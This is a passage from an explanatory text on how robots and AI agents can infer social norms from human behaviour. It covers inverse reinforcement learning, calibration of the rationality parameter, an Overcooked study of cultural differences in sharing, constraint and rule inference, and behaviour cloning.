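1. Choose the features that the reward may depend on, such as the length of a route and whether it crosses between two talkers.
2. Assume how people choose between actions with different rewards.
3. Find the weights on the features that make the recorded behaviour likely.
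4. Give the reward function to a planner, which looks for the actions with the highest reward, including in places where nobody has recorded anything.

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that learns from an expert's routes across a city. If the robot infers that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, it can look for such roads in parts of the city the expert never visited.

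The choice of features limits which norms the reward function can express. If the researcher records only how close each walker came to the nearest person, no weight on that feature can distinguish passing behind a talker from passing between two talkers. Some researchers therefore use a neural network to find some of the features. Kathuria, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn a map of rewards for a robot from people's paths and the geometry of the scene. A network may pick up a factor that nobody thought of, but it is much harder to interpret than a single weight.

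### Maximum-entropy IRL

If every weight is zero, all routes score the same, and anything people do counts as optimal. Inferring the norm therefore requires more than finding weights under which the walkers did as well as possible.

An older idea is to match feature counts, which are the totals of features along a path, such as the metres walked or the number of crossings. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that if the robot's average counts equal the walkers' averages, and the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, the robot earns the same reward as the walkers did, even if nobody knows the true weights. But many different mixtures of paths have the same averages.

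Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the mixture with the highest entropy, which is the one that spreads probability as evenly as the matching allows. It therefore contains no preference between paths beyond what the matching requires. The result is a simple formula:

P(path) = exp(β × reward of the path) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(β × reward) over all available paths, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably people choose the higher-reward path. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always take the best path. β is the inverse of the λ in the model of teaching. Ziebart and colleagues leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1.

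To find the weights, the learner starts with a guess and adjusts each weight in the direction of

observed feature count − expected feature count

The first number is the average in the recordings, and the second is the average the formula predicts under the current weights. When β = 1, their difference is the gradient, or slope, of the average log-probability of the recordings. For other values of β, the gradient is this difference multiplied by β. When the difference reaches zero, the weights make the recordings as likely as possible.

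Suppose that one person in ten in the corridor walks between the talkers, that β is 1, and that the learner starts with w = 0. The formula then predicts that 88% will walk between them. The expected count of crossings (0.88) is higher than the observed count (0.10), so the learner raises w to make crossing less attractive. The prediction falls to 50% at w = 2, 27% at w = 3 and 10% at w = 4.2, where it matches the observed rate and the learner stops.

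Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who had covered more than 100,000 miles. The features were counts such as the miles on each type of road and the number of turns of each kind. On trips not used in training, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's real one, compared with 72% for a planner that always took the fastest route. The researchers then converted the weights into seconds of driving, so that each kind of turn counted as a certain amount of time. The weight on an interruption can be converted into metres in the same way.

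The formula also fits the two colleagues who pass on opposite sides of the talkers, because it can give both routes a high probability and the route through the middle a low one. *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues, models pedestrians in a similar way, including both the decision to go left or right and the natural variation between people's paths.

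### How strong is the norm in the corridor?

With only two routes, nobody needs an algorithm. Going round costs 2 extra metres at 1 point each, and passing between the talkers costs an unknown w. Dividing one route's probability by the other's cancels Z and leaves

ln(share going round / share going between) = β(w − 2)

If 9 of 10 people go round, the left side is ln 9, or about 2.2. With β = 1, w is 4.2, and with β = 0.5, it is 6.4. So the same ten walks imply that people would walk 4.2 or 6.4 extra metres to avoid an interruption, depending on the value of β the researcher assumed.

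More walks at the same spot would not help, since they would only measure the 90% more precisely. But suppose that going round in a second corridor adds 4 metres, and that 60% of people still do it. Then

β(w − 4) = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41

Subtracting this equation from the first gives 2β ≈ 1.79. So β is about 0.90 and w is about 4.45.

This suggests that researchers recording norms should vary the effort that complying takes. A stronger norm is one that people follow even when it takes more effort, and here half of them would stop complying at a detour of about 4.45 metres. High compliance at a single short detour is weak evidence of a strong norm, because careful people would go round almost every time even if w were only slightly above 2. The most useful recordings come from detours on either side of the length at which people split evenly. An office has few corridors, but the researcher can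 vary the detour by moving a table or asking the talkers to stand somewhere else.

The answer depends on β being the same in both corridors and on each extra metre reducing the reward by the same amount. The first assumption would be false if people hurry more in one corridor. If people mind the third and fourth metres more than the first two, so that a 4-metre detour reduces the reward by 5 points, the same walks give β ≈ 0.60 and w ≈ 5.7.

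A third detour can test both assumptions together. If β is 0.90 and w is 4.45, about 20% of people should accept a detour of 6 metres. If 40% accept it, at least one assumption is wrong.

Sample size also affects how much the researcher can infer. With 100 walkers at each of the two detours, a rough 95% interval for w runs from 3.9 to 5.0. With only ten at each, the researcher could barely rule out that β is zero, which would mean the walkers chose at random.

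### What β measures

β reflects differences between people as well as carelessness. Suppose nobody in the corridor ever slips, but one person in ten has a w below 2, three have a w between 2 and 4, and six have a w above 4. Then 90% accept the short detour and 60% accept the long one, exactly as before. The formula would still give a single w of 4.45 and a moderate β, even though the variation comes entirely from disagreement. To tell these cases apart, the researcher has to record the same people several times, because each person's choices will vary from one walk to the next if people slip but stay consistent if they only disagree.

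Researchers often set β to 1, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that it cannot be estimated without a calibration reward, meaning a task in which the researcher already knows what people are trying to achieve. In the two-corridor example, the assumption that every metre subtracts 1 point serves as the calibration. Observing people in an empty corridor would calibrate β more directly. When nobody is talking, the only known difference between the routes is 2 metres, and with β = 0.90 about one person in seven should still take the longer one. If half of them do, something else attracts people to the wall, and the researcher should find out what it is before she attributes detours to the norm.

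*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested calibration with simulated people on small coloured grids. The learner first estimated β from 20 responses under four known reward functions, then inferred an unknown reward function from five more responses. When the simulated people chose badly, calibration worked much better than assuming β = 1, and about as well as knowing the true value. Calibration also helped in a study with real people, whose mistakes may not fit the formula.

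Ghosal and colleagues advise assuming a low β when its true value is uncertain. A learner that assumes people are very reliable has to treat every slip as meaningful. If the true w is 4.45 and the learner assumes β = 5, it would expect only about one person in 200,000 to cut between the talkers. After seeing a single person do it, the learner would nearly rule out the correct w. A learner that assumes a low β stays less certain, which does little harm if people are in fact reliable.

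For norms, whether it is safer to guess β too low or too high depends on what most people do. If most people comply, guessing too low makes w too large, which only makes the robot too polite. But if 9 of 10 people cut through, the formula gives w = −0.2 for β = 1 and w = −2.4 for β = 0.5. A robot planning with the second value would go out of its way to interrupt people.

The value of β also affects which kind of evidence to collect. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when people chose carelessly and less informative when they chose carefully. It is therefore not always best to start with a demonstration and refine it with comparisons, as DemPref does.

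### Bayesian IRL

Maximum-entropy IRL returns one set of weights. Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, instead uses Bayes' rule to give every candidate reward function R a probability, as the learner in the model of teaching does:

P(R | recordings) ∝ P(recordings | R) × P(R)

P(R) is called the prior and the left side the posterior. For P(recordings | R), the learner takes each recorded action and calculates

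exp(β × Q of that action) / sum of exp(β × Q) over all available actions

and then multiplies the results together. Q has the same meaning as in the model of teaching, and in the corridor it is just the score of the route.

Suppose w could be 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 metres, all equally likely at first, and 9 of 10 people go round. This gives the following posterior.

| w | If β = 1 | If β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
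| 0 | under 1% | under 1% |
| 2 | 2% | 1% |
| 4 | 67% | 19% |
| 6 | 27% | 44% |
| 8 | 4% | 36% |

The recordings rule out indifference to the norm under either assumption, but they leave its strength quite uncertain. A single estimate of 4.2 or 6.4 would hide that uncertainty. The researcher can also put a prior on β, so that the posterior reflects uncertainty about both β and the norm's strength.

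The robot can plan using the average of the candidate reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the best policy for this average has the smallest expected loss over the posterior. With β = 1, the average w is about 4.7 metres. Averaging is sensible when overestimating w is about as bad as underestimating it. If one unforgivable interruption matters more than many wasted metres, the researcher may prefer a policy that performs acceptably even under the highest plausible w.

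The prior is a natural place to include what people say about the norm. If everyone interviewed agrees that interrupting is at least slightly rude, the researcher can give negative values of w a probability of zero, which rules out the robot that seeks out conversations. Ramachandran and Amir similarly used background knowledge for simulated adventure games, assuming that similar situations have similar rewards. But a confident prior can outweigh the recordings, so a stated rule with unknown exceptions should get only a weak prior.

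The two formulas can give the same walks different probabilities, because the first compares whole paths and the second compares actions one at a time. Ziebart and colleagues show this with three equally good paths, two of which begin with the same step. Their whole-path formula gives each path a probability of one third. The action-by-action formula gives one half to the path with a different first step and one quarter to each of the others.

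Something similar could happen in the corridor if there were two equally good ways round the talkers, one on each side of a plant by the wall, and people chose between them only after turning off. If 9 of 10 people go round and β is 1, the action-by-action formula still gives w = 4.2. The path formula gives 3.5, because under it a second polite route makes going round more likely even without a norm. Neither is obviously right, because the answer depends on whether people see the two sides of the plant as separate options. The researcher should at least avoid listing dozens of nearly identical routes of one kind and only one of the other.

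### Keeping track of uncertainty in larger problems

With five candidates and two routes, the calculation can be done by hand. For a real building, the original Bayesian method has to recompute the best behaviour each time it moves to another candidate reward function, which is slow. Faster methods usually gave up some or all of the information about uncertainty.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) gets round this by inferring Q-values first and then computing rewards from them. Computing Q-values from rewards takes a lot of planning, but the reverse is easy because the reward for an action is its Q-value minus the discounted value of the best that one can do afterwards. The method trains a neural network to give a range of plausible Q-values for each action, then converts those ranges into ranges of rewards.

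In tests on 100 random grids with five short demonstrations each, the method's 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time. An earlier fast method's intervals contained it only 52% of the time, so that method was badly overconfident. The new method also learned two Atari games from raw screen images, a first for Bayesian IRL, and played them about as well as a strong method that gives no intervals.

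Reliable uncertainty ranges are useful for learning norms because they let the learner work out what to record next. In a simulated moon landing, choosing the starting points of new demonstrations this way worked much better than choosing them at random. In an office, the same approach could help choose which detour to set up. But the demonstrators in the grids and the Atari games were programs that made choices using the formula the method assumes. With real walkers, the ranges can be reliable only if the formula describes the walkers' choices well.

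### Learning how much people share

*Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest test of IRL on a social behaviour. The researchers tested whether an AI agent could learn how generous a group of people is by watching them play a game. Through three online platforms, they recruited 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. They expected the Latino participants to share more because earlier research had described Latino culture as more collectivist.

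Participants played a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks make onion soup in separate halves of a kitchen. Each soup needs three onions and earns its cook 10 points, and a round lasts 60 seconds. The left cook has onions close to the stove, while the right cook has to walk much further for them. The left cook can put an onion on a bridge between the two halves for the right cook, but this takes time the left cook could have spent making more soup.

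In the first round, each participant played on the left. The cook on the right was a bot, though participants did not know this. It called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed. White participants shared an average of 0.14 onions for each soup they delivered, and Latino participants shared 0.24 (p < 0.001).

The difference is moderate, at roughly 0.4 standard deviations, so the groups overlapped considerably. Women also made up 78% of the White group but only 52% of the Latino group, and men shared more than women. Oliveira and colleagues report that the gender effect was twice as large as the cultural difference, but that the Latino participants still shared significantly more. The researchers paid everyone a flat $2, so participants who gave away an onion lost points but no money. They acknowledge that the difference between the groups might have been larger or smaller if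 soup had earned participants money.

### What the agents learned

The researchers cut the first-round recordings into 2,958 short demonstrations. Each began when a participant picked up an onion and ended when she put it in her own pot or on the bridge. In 476 of them, or 16%, the onion went to the other cook.

They then described each moment of the game with 18 numbers covering the cook's position relative to the onions, the stove and the bridge, which way she was facing, and who had an onion. A small neural network turned these numbers into a reward. As in maximum-entropy IRL, the training signal was an observed value minus an expected one, but here the values were how often people and the agent visited each situation. The researchers trained one agent on the White participants' demonstrations and another on the Latino participants'. For reference, they trained a third only on demonstrations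 of sharing and a fourth only on those of keeping.

Dividing the average reward for a sharing path by the average reward for a cooking path gives a measure of how much each agent values sharing. By this measure, the agent trained on Latino participants valued sharing more than the one trained on White participants, and both fell between the two reference agents. The weights show the same difference. Both agents put a high value on onions in their own pot. With that value scaled to 1, the reward for the other cook having an onion was 0.27 for the Latino-trained agent and 0.08 for the White-trained one.

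This gap is much larger than the one in behaviour, and it is hard to know how seriously to take it. Every participant in the first round used the same kitchen, so what a cook gave up by helping never varied. As in the corridor, the data cannot separate how much people cared from how reliably they chose. Suppose that giving away an onion is worth 1 point less to a cook than using it. With β = 2 she gives away 12% of her onions, and with β = 1 she gives away 27%. A group that chose less reliably would therefore look more generous, even if its members valued sharing no more than anyone else. I know of no reason to think this happened, but the design cannot rule it out.

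The features are another weak point. Oliveira and colleagues wrote them by hand for this game and adjusted them in light of the training results. Two of the features, whether an onion is on the bridge and whether the other cook has one, come close to defining helping. The researchers already knew which behaviour they were looking for and used IRL to estimate its weight. That weight is what is missing when people can already state a norm in outline, but a norm that nobody has noticed would have no feature on the list.

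### New kitchens and a different task

A reward function should be useful in situations without recorded demonstrations, and the researchers tested this in two ways. First, they created six new kitchens by moving the onions, the counters and the player. Helping took fewer steps than cooking in three kitchens, more in two, and about the same number in one. Without further training, the Latino-trained agent valued sharing more than the White-trained agent did in all six.

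This shows that the difference between the agents does not depend on one floor plan. But the researchers compared the agents with each other, not with people playing in the new kitchens. People might stop sharing altogether when the bridge is far away, or share much more when it is close. Recording them would have been especially valuable because the six kitchens differ in how much effort helping takes, and the first-round data lack that variation.

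The second test replaced the kitchen with a donation task. One agent starts with 5 units of money and another with 2. Both have small, unpredictable expenses, and the first receives a much larger salary. At each of 100 time steps, the first agent either keeps its money or gives away 1 unit. The Latino-trained agent donated more often than the White-trained one, and both tended to give when they had plenty and the other agent had run out of money. The result held when the researchers changed the length of the task and the size of the expenses.

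The researchers, not the learner, mapped onions to money. They replaced "onions in pot" with "I have the resource" and "other agent has onion" with "other agent has the resource", copied the two weights, and added a penalty for running out of money. With this setup, an agent with a weight of 0.27 on the other's money was almost certain to be at least as generous as one with a weight of 0.08. The mapping is also debatable, since an onion in the pot is already committed to earning points, while money in hand can still be given away.

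The donation task shows that a reward function can transfer to a new problem once somebody has translated its features. No people played it, so it does not test whether human generosity transfers in the same way. Oliveira and colleagues suggest testing this next. As a reason for doubt, they cite a finding that Maasai men played a standard trust game differently when researchers described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

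### What happened after people received help

In the second round, participants moved to the disadvantaged side of the kitchen. Half of them, chosen at random, met a bot that left onions on the bridge for them, and the other half met one that never did. In the third round, all participants returned to the left side. Those who had received help roughly doubled their sharing compared with the first round (p < 0.0001), while the others' sharing hardly changed (p = 0.44). The difference between White and Latino participants was no longer statistically significant.

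One minute of a bot's behaviour changed people's sharing considerably. The agents learned only from the first round, and none of their 18 features describes what the other cook did earlier. Their reward functions therefore cannot express a rule like "help people who help", and the agents would have predicted the same sharing in the third round as in the first. The original Bayesian IRL has the same limitation, because Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator's policy does not change over time.

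The pattern fits Bicchieri's account of social norms, in which people prefer to comply if they expect others to. Participants may also have been repaying a favour, or have concluded that sharing was how to play the game. A researcher could start to distinguish these explanations by adding a feature for whether the other cook had helped before, and by having some participants meet a new partner in the third round. In the corridor, the researcher could similarly record whether a walker had just seen somebody else go round.

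Sharing also varied widely within each group, with a standard deviation larger than the mean in both. Since nobody could share a negative amount, many participants probably shared little while a few shared a lot. An agent trained on all of a group's demonstrations learns a moderate willingness to share, which may describe few people in the group. In the University of Washington's announcement of the study, its senior author, Rajesh Rao, suggests that a company could tune its model to a culture's values before deploying it there. But the groups overlap so much that treating individual users according to their group's average would often be wrong, and many people would reasonably resent it.

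### Whether the agents learned a norm

The researchers collected participants' age, gender, education and political orientation, but did not ask what participants thought about sharing. They say they measured only behaviour and did not examine beliefs or intentions towards the other player.

The agents may not have learned an injunctive norm at all. A participant who kept every onion may have believed that she ought to help but wanted the points more, in which case her play was evidence only of the descriptive norm. Asking participants directly might also have revealed everything that IRL found. "Should you help a cook who has further to walk?" is easy to answer, and the people who shared more might have answered yes beforehand.

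Three additions would have addressed both with little extra work. Participants could have said before playing how many onions they expected to share, and afterwards how many a considerate player would share. A second group could have judged recordings of other people's rounds. If the learned weights predicted those judgments in the six new kitchens better than the participants' stated answers did, that would be good evidence that the recordings contained something people could not put into words.

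## Inferring the norm as a constraint or rule

The agents in the *Overcooked* experiment could not have learned to help people who had helped them, because their reward depended only on what was happening in the kitchen at that moment. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) had already argued in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* that such a reward cannot express a norm about a sequence of events, is hard for people to interpret, and may not carry over to new surroundings. They conclude that AI systems need to represent norms explicitly to reason about them with people.

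Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, illustrate the first objection with a simulated robot carer. Every so often, the patient signals that she wants care or no longer wants it, and the robot should act on her latest signal. The researchers had a program demonstrate this behavior and applied an early IRL algorithm to the demonstrations. In each of 500 trials, the robot that learned from the inferred reward did the wrong thing in 30% to 70% of time steps.

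The example supports the objection less than it seems to, because the robot's description of the situation included whether it had given care a moment earlier. A robot that carried on until the next signal would therefore have followed the norm without any extra memory. The inference failed because the reward depended only on the situation, not on what the robot did in it. But the objection still applies when the current situation doesn't show what happened before, as in the kitchen.

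Adding the missing memory to the situation, for example a note of the patient's latest signal, requires the designer to know what to record. Kasenberg and colleagues argue that a designer who knows this practically knows the norm already. This is especially a problem for tacit norms, since nobody can say what matters. Recording everything doesn't work either, because each yes-or-no fact doubles the number of situations. Ten facts multiply it by 1,024, and a robot that remembers its whole history never meets the same situation twice. Some of the methods below instead learn what to remember along with the norm.

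### Looking for the missing prohibition

A constraint rules out certain actions or situations, whatever goal someone is pursuing. An example is "Never walk between people who are talking", which amounts to an infinite w. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour. Researchers therefore usually take the goal as known and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour that the goal does not.

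Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this by looking for tempting paths that nobody took.

1. Fix the goal. It can be a simple assumption, such as that people want to walk as little as possible, or a reward function inferred from people's behaviour before the constraint applied.
2. Calculate how likely people with that goal would be to take each path if nothing were off limits.
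3. List candidate constraints, each of which forbids one place, action or feature. Discard any that would forbid something a demonstrator did.
4. For each remaining candidate, add up the probabilities of the paths it would rule out. Adopt the candidate with the highest total.
5. Recalculate and repeat until another constraint would barely improve the match between predicted and recorded paths.

Suppose ten people all take the 12-metre route round the talkers, and β is 1. If nothing is off limits, 88% of people should take the 10-metre route between them, and the chance that all ten go round is less than one in a billion. If the gap is off limits, all ten should go round, as the recordings show. Suppose there is also a 20-metre route through a kitchen, which nobody takes. Only about one person in 25,000 would take it if nothing were off limits, so forbidding it barely makes the recordings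 more likely.

Without the stopping rule in step 5, the best explanation would be that everything nobody did is forbidden. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an alternative to this rule, subtracting a penalty that grows with the number of constraints. Adding constraints one at a time may miss the best combination, but Scobee and Sastry prove that their method always rules out at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size would.

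They tested the method on 16 volunteers walking across a floor, which they divided into one-foot squares. They inferred the goal from walks across the empty floor and then put an obstacle in the middle. The method detected the obstacle, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and wrongly ruled out three others. When inferring a norm, one could also infer the goal from the empty-corridor recordings that calibrate β.

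An obstacle is an easy case because everyone avoids it. But if one person in ten cuts between the people talking, step 3 discards the prohibition the researcher is looking for. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this limitation. Removing the violations beforehand would solve the problem, but the researcher would already have to know the norm to recognise them.

### Penalties instead of prohibitions

A soft constraint is one that people can break at a price. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021), in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, keep the known goal and subtract a penalty for each feature:

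reward = reward for the goal − penalties

The learner keeps the goal fixed and finds the penalties by maximum-entropy IRL. The corridor's reward function already has this form, with length as the known goal and w as the penalty, so the method has the same difficulty telling a strong norm from careful walkers.

Glazier and colleagues also convert each penalty into a probability that something is forbidden, by comparing the penalty with the spread of the rewards. A penalty of one standard deviation becomes 50%, and a penalty of two becomes 73%. But a penalty of zero still becomes 27%, so it seems safer to treat the result as a score than as a probability.

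On simulated grids, this method recovered strict prohibitions better than Scobee and Sastry's when there were few demonstrations and about as well when there were more. It also recovered soft constraints when 10% of actions failed at random, but these constraints were still fairly strong. The demonstrators were programs that lost 50 points for breaking a constraint and 4 for each ordinary step, so they would take up to 12 extra steps to avoid a violation. Weaker norms would be harder to detect.

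An agent with a goal and a set of penalties still has to weigh one against the other. Glazier and colleagues used a psychological model in which attention switches between the two considerations until one option has built up enough support. Agents using this model took shorter paths and broke fewer constraints than agents that averaged the two. The researchers describe the agents' trade-offs as human-like, but they had not yet compared them with people's.

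### Shared norms and private reasons

People have their own goals, but a shared norm influences all of them. Tan and Ong (2019) base their method on this difference in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*. If people who want different things all do the same thing, a norm is a likely explanation.

Suppose the two routes in the corridor are equally long, and people go round the talkers 95% of the time if there is a norm and half the time if there isn't. A newly arrived observer gives the norm a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. By Bayes' rule, each person who goes round multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. After five people have gone round, the odds are about 2.75 to 1, and the probability is 73%. If a sixth person then walks through, the odds are multiplied by 0.05/0.5, or 0.1, and the probability falls to 22%.

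One violation therefore outweighs three people who comply. It would eliminate the norm in Scobee and Sastry's method, but here it only makes the norm less likely. How much less likely depends on how strictly the observer assumes people follow norms. If the observer assumes they comply only 80% of the time, the same five people raise the probability to 54%, and the violation lowers it to 32%.

The calculation treats the five walks as independent, which is reasonable for five people with different goals but not for one person who walks past five times. She may like the wall, or want to look at the noticeboard. Suppose that without a norm, half of people always go round out of habit and the other half never do, and that with a norm, 95% always go round. Her first walk then raises the probability of a norm from 10% to 17%, and the other four add nothing. Real habits are less rigid, so five walks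 by one person should raise the probability to somewhere between 17% and 73%.

Five different people may also share a private reason for taking a detour. If they are all going to a coffee machine by the wall, their detours are weak evidence of a norm about the talkers. If they are heading for five different doors, a single norm would explain detours that would otherwise each need a separate explanation. The researcher should therefore record where people are going as well as who they are.

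Going round is even stronger evidence of a norm when it makes the route longer. If it adds 2 metres and β is 1, only 12% of people would do it without a norm. If 90% would do it with one, each person who goes round multiplies the odds that the norm exists by about 7.5, and two people raise the probability from 10% to 86%.

None of this distinguishes a norm from a shared habit such as brushing one's teeth, but a reaction can help. Suppose one of the talkers objects to the person who walked through, and such an objection occurs 40% of the time if there is a norm and 5% of the time if there isn't. The odds of a norm rise eightfold, and its probability goes from 22% back up to 69%.

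### Whether people reason this way

Tan and Ong tested the idea on 200 people in the United States, using two illustrated stories. In one, a diner leaves a tray on the table, and another diner either asks them to return it or says nothing. In the other, someone drops crumpled paper in the street, and a passer-by either objects or doesn't.

Some participants estimated separate probabilities, such as how likely it was that a norm existed and how likely a person who did not want to return a tray would be to return it anyway. The researchers combined these estimates using Bayes' rule to predict the judgments of about 50 other participants per story, who inferred norms and desires from the characters' actions. They tested three accounts of how norms work and two simpler versions that left out either norms or desires. The table shows how closely each set of predictions correlated with the judgments.

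| What influences behaviour | Trays | Litter |
|---|---|---|
| Desires and a norm that affects both desires and actions | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Desires and a norm that affects only actions | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desires and a norm that affects only desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires alone | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| A norm alone | 0.384 | 0.461 |

People combined evidence from different characters. They thought a norm less likely after seeing someone break it, and more likely again after a rebuke. It is less clear how they think norms work. Participants' separate answers supported the first account, but in the tray story that account did no better than one based on desires alone. The litter story distinguishes the accounts better, perhaps because a ban on littering more often conflicts with what people want.

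The stories were about familiar norms that participants could easily have stated, and the researchers named the norm when asking about it. The experiment therefore supports this way of judging whether a given norm exists, but does not test whether people or machines can discover a norm that nobody has thought of.

### Learning many norms from a group

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, had a learner choose among 68 candidate norms. It watched three simulated agents gather apples, clean a river and pay each other while following five of those norms. For each candidate, the learner calculated how likely the agents' actions would be if that were the only norm, and used the result to update that norm's probability. It learned most of the five within 300 time steps, whereas earlier trial-and-error methods needed millions.

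By the end, the learner had accepted 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. Some of the false norms were rules that nobody had occasion to break. Others overlapped with real norms, and because the learner evaluated each candidate separately, it could not account for another norm already explaining the same behaviour.

The learner also missed a real norm that required farmers to pay the cleaner. Farmers had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed, and after 300 steps the learner gave the norm an average probability of only 40%. An observer of the corridor could make the same mistake. If a trolley blocks the way round, people will walk between the talkers even if they strongly disapprove of it, so the observer should not count those walks as violations.

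In another simulation, Oldenburg and Tan left out the experienced agents and let three learners watch one another. The learners came to agree on norms that none of them had started with, many of which served no purpose. Several robots in one office could similarly confirm each other's guesses, so it would be sensible for them to learn only from people.

### Rules about sequences

Kasenberg and colleagues express norms in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with terms about time, such as "always", "at some point", "at the next step" and "until". A corridor rule might be "always, if two people are talking, stay out of the gap between them until they stop or one of them beckons". Their search for such rules, which Kasenberg and Scheutz introduced in 2017, works roughly as follows.

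1. Propose rules that combine recorded facts, such as "talking" and "in the gap", with the terms about time.
2. For each rule, build a small memory that keeps only what is necessary to tell whether someone is following it. The corridor rule has to keep track of whether anyone has beckoned.
3. Count the fewest moments one would have to delete from a recording for the rule to hold throughout. This number is the violation cost, and later moments count for less.
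4. Compare the demonstrators' cost with that of random behaviour. A good rule is one that demonstrators keep and random behaviour breaks.
5. Keep the rules that best combine shortness with a large difference in cost, alter and recombine them, and return to step 2.

This is the third option for dealing with memory, because the search finds the rule together with what must be remembered to apply it. People can also read and correct the result. But the researcher still has to supply the basic facts, and if nobody records beckoning, the search can't find a rule that includes it. The search is also slow. Kasenberg and colleagues did not run it on the robot carer, and they expect finding the consent norm would take a long time.

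The researchers also ran the method on demonstrators that followed no norm, which were programs pursuing random rewards on a small grid. In many of the 50 trials, an agent following the inferred rules earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrator. The researchers take this to suggest that rules can usefully summarise any kind of behaviour. It also means that finding a rule that fits does not show that the demonstrators were following one.

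When rules conflict, an agent has to know which matters more. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, infer this from demonstrations. The researcher supplies the rules, and the learner adjusts a weight for each until the behaviour that minimises the total weighted violation resembles the demonstrations. Suppose "stay out of the gap" has a weight of 0.8 and "don't be late" a weight of 0.2, and each second of violation adds the rule's weight to the total. Crossing the gap for one second adds 0.8. Going round is better if it makes the walker 3 seconds late, which adds 0.6, but worse if it makes her 5 seconds late, which adds 1.0.

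These weights do the same job as w, and a set of weighted rules is in effect a reward function that can depend on past events. Measuring violations by their duration is also questionable, as Kasenberg and Scheutz recognise. Someone who pushes through a conversation in half a second has hardly behaved better than someone who passes through slowly and apologises. Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method only on a grid of nine cells with two simple rules.

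### Norms that depend on context

A domestic robot should respect people's privacy when entering a bathroom but can usually go straight into a kitchen. *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents* (Guo, Wang and colleagues) handles such differences by separating the situation, such as where the robot is, from the context, such as who is present and what they want. The framework learns one reward function for the task, one for each norm, and a function that weights them according to the current context.

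The separation saves a lot of computation. If ten guests at a party may each want a drink or not, there are 1,024 possible contexts, and a standard method has to plan for every possible change from one to another. With one reward function for each guest and one for the task, there are only 11 to learn, and each additional guest adds one more.

Guo and colleagues tested this on a simulated waiter and on a car carrying supplies for a marathon runner. Each had to approach people who needed something and keep away from those who didn't. The demonstrators were again programs, and each task had 500 demonstrations. The new method's running time grew in proportion to the number of guests or supply points, while that of three standard IRL methods grew exponentially. With five supply points, the new method learned to help the runner without interrupting often, while Bayesian IRL did not learn to distinguish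 when the runner needed help from when he didn't.

In the corridor, the method could learn that the gap matters when people are talking and not when they are waiting in silence. But it assumes that the robot's actions do not affect the context. Talkers may stop when a robot approaches, and a robot that ignores its effect on them could conclude that the gap is now free.

### Obligations and permissions

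In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little infer norms without estimating rewards or probabilities. If all demonstrators take the same action in a situation, the learner treats that action as obligatory. If they take different actions, it treats each of those actions as permitted. It treats any action that no demonstrator takes in that situation as forbidden.

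They tested this in a simulated supermarket, where a program they had trained to avoid norm violations gave 1,000 demonstrations of fetching a basket. The learner found a single obligatory action in 278 of the 349 positions where it had to choose an action. This left so few choices that it could fetch the basket almost from the start, without breaking any norms, while an ordinary learner needed about 1,500 practice runs to do the task reliably. Maximum-entropy IRL took about 50 hours.

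Most of these obligations were probably efficient steps towards the basket, as Scheutz and Little acknowledge. The learner cannot tell whether people avoid an action because it is rude or because it is pointless. It also cannot determine what to do if chance puts it in a position that no demonstrator visited. And it relies on demonstrators who never break a norm, because if even one person cut between the talkers, the learner would treat doing so as permitted.

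Obligations tied to positions on one floor plan are of little use in another shop, so Scheutz and Little added a second step. The learner compared two shopping trips, found places that both shoppers visited, and checked which facts changed between one shared place and the next. It inferred that a shopper must at some point get a basket, put items in it, pay and leave. These rules would carry over to other shops, but only paying is plausibly a norm. The rest are parts of shopping. Scobee and Sastry's approach could help distinguish the two. Leaving without paying would save time and money, so if nobody does it, something is probably stopping them, whereas a shopper with a long list has her own reasons for taking a basket.

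## Copying behaviour directly and using language models

Reward functions, constraints and rules all describe what people care about, and a planner then has to turn the description into actions. Behaviour cloning skips the description and adjusts the policy to make the recorded actions as likely as possible. This means minimising

loss = −average of ln π(action | situation)

where π(action | situation) is the probability that the policy gives to what the demonstrator did. If 9 of 10 people go round the talkers, a policy that goes round half the time has a loss of 0.69. The lowest possible loss is 0.33, for a policy that goes round 90% of the time.

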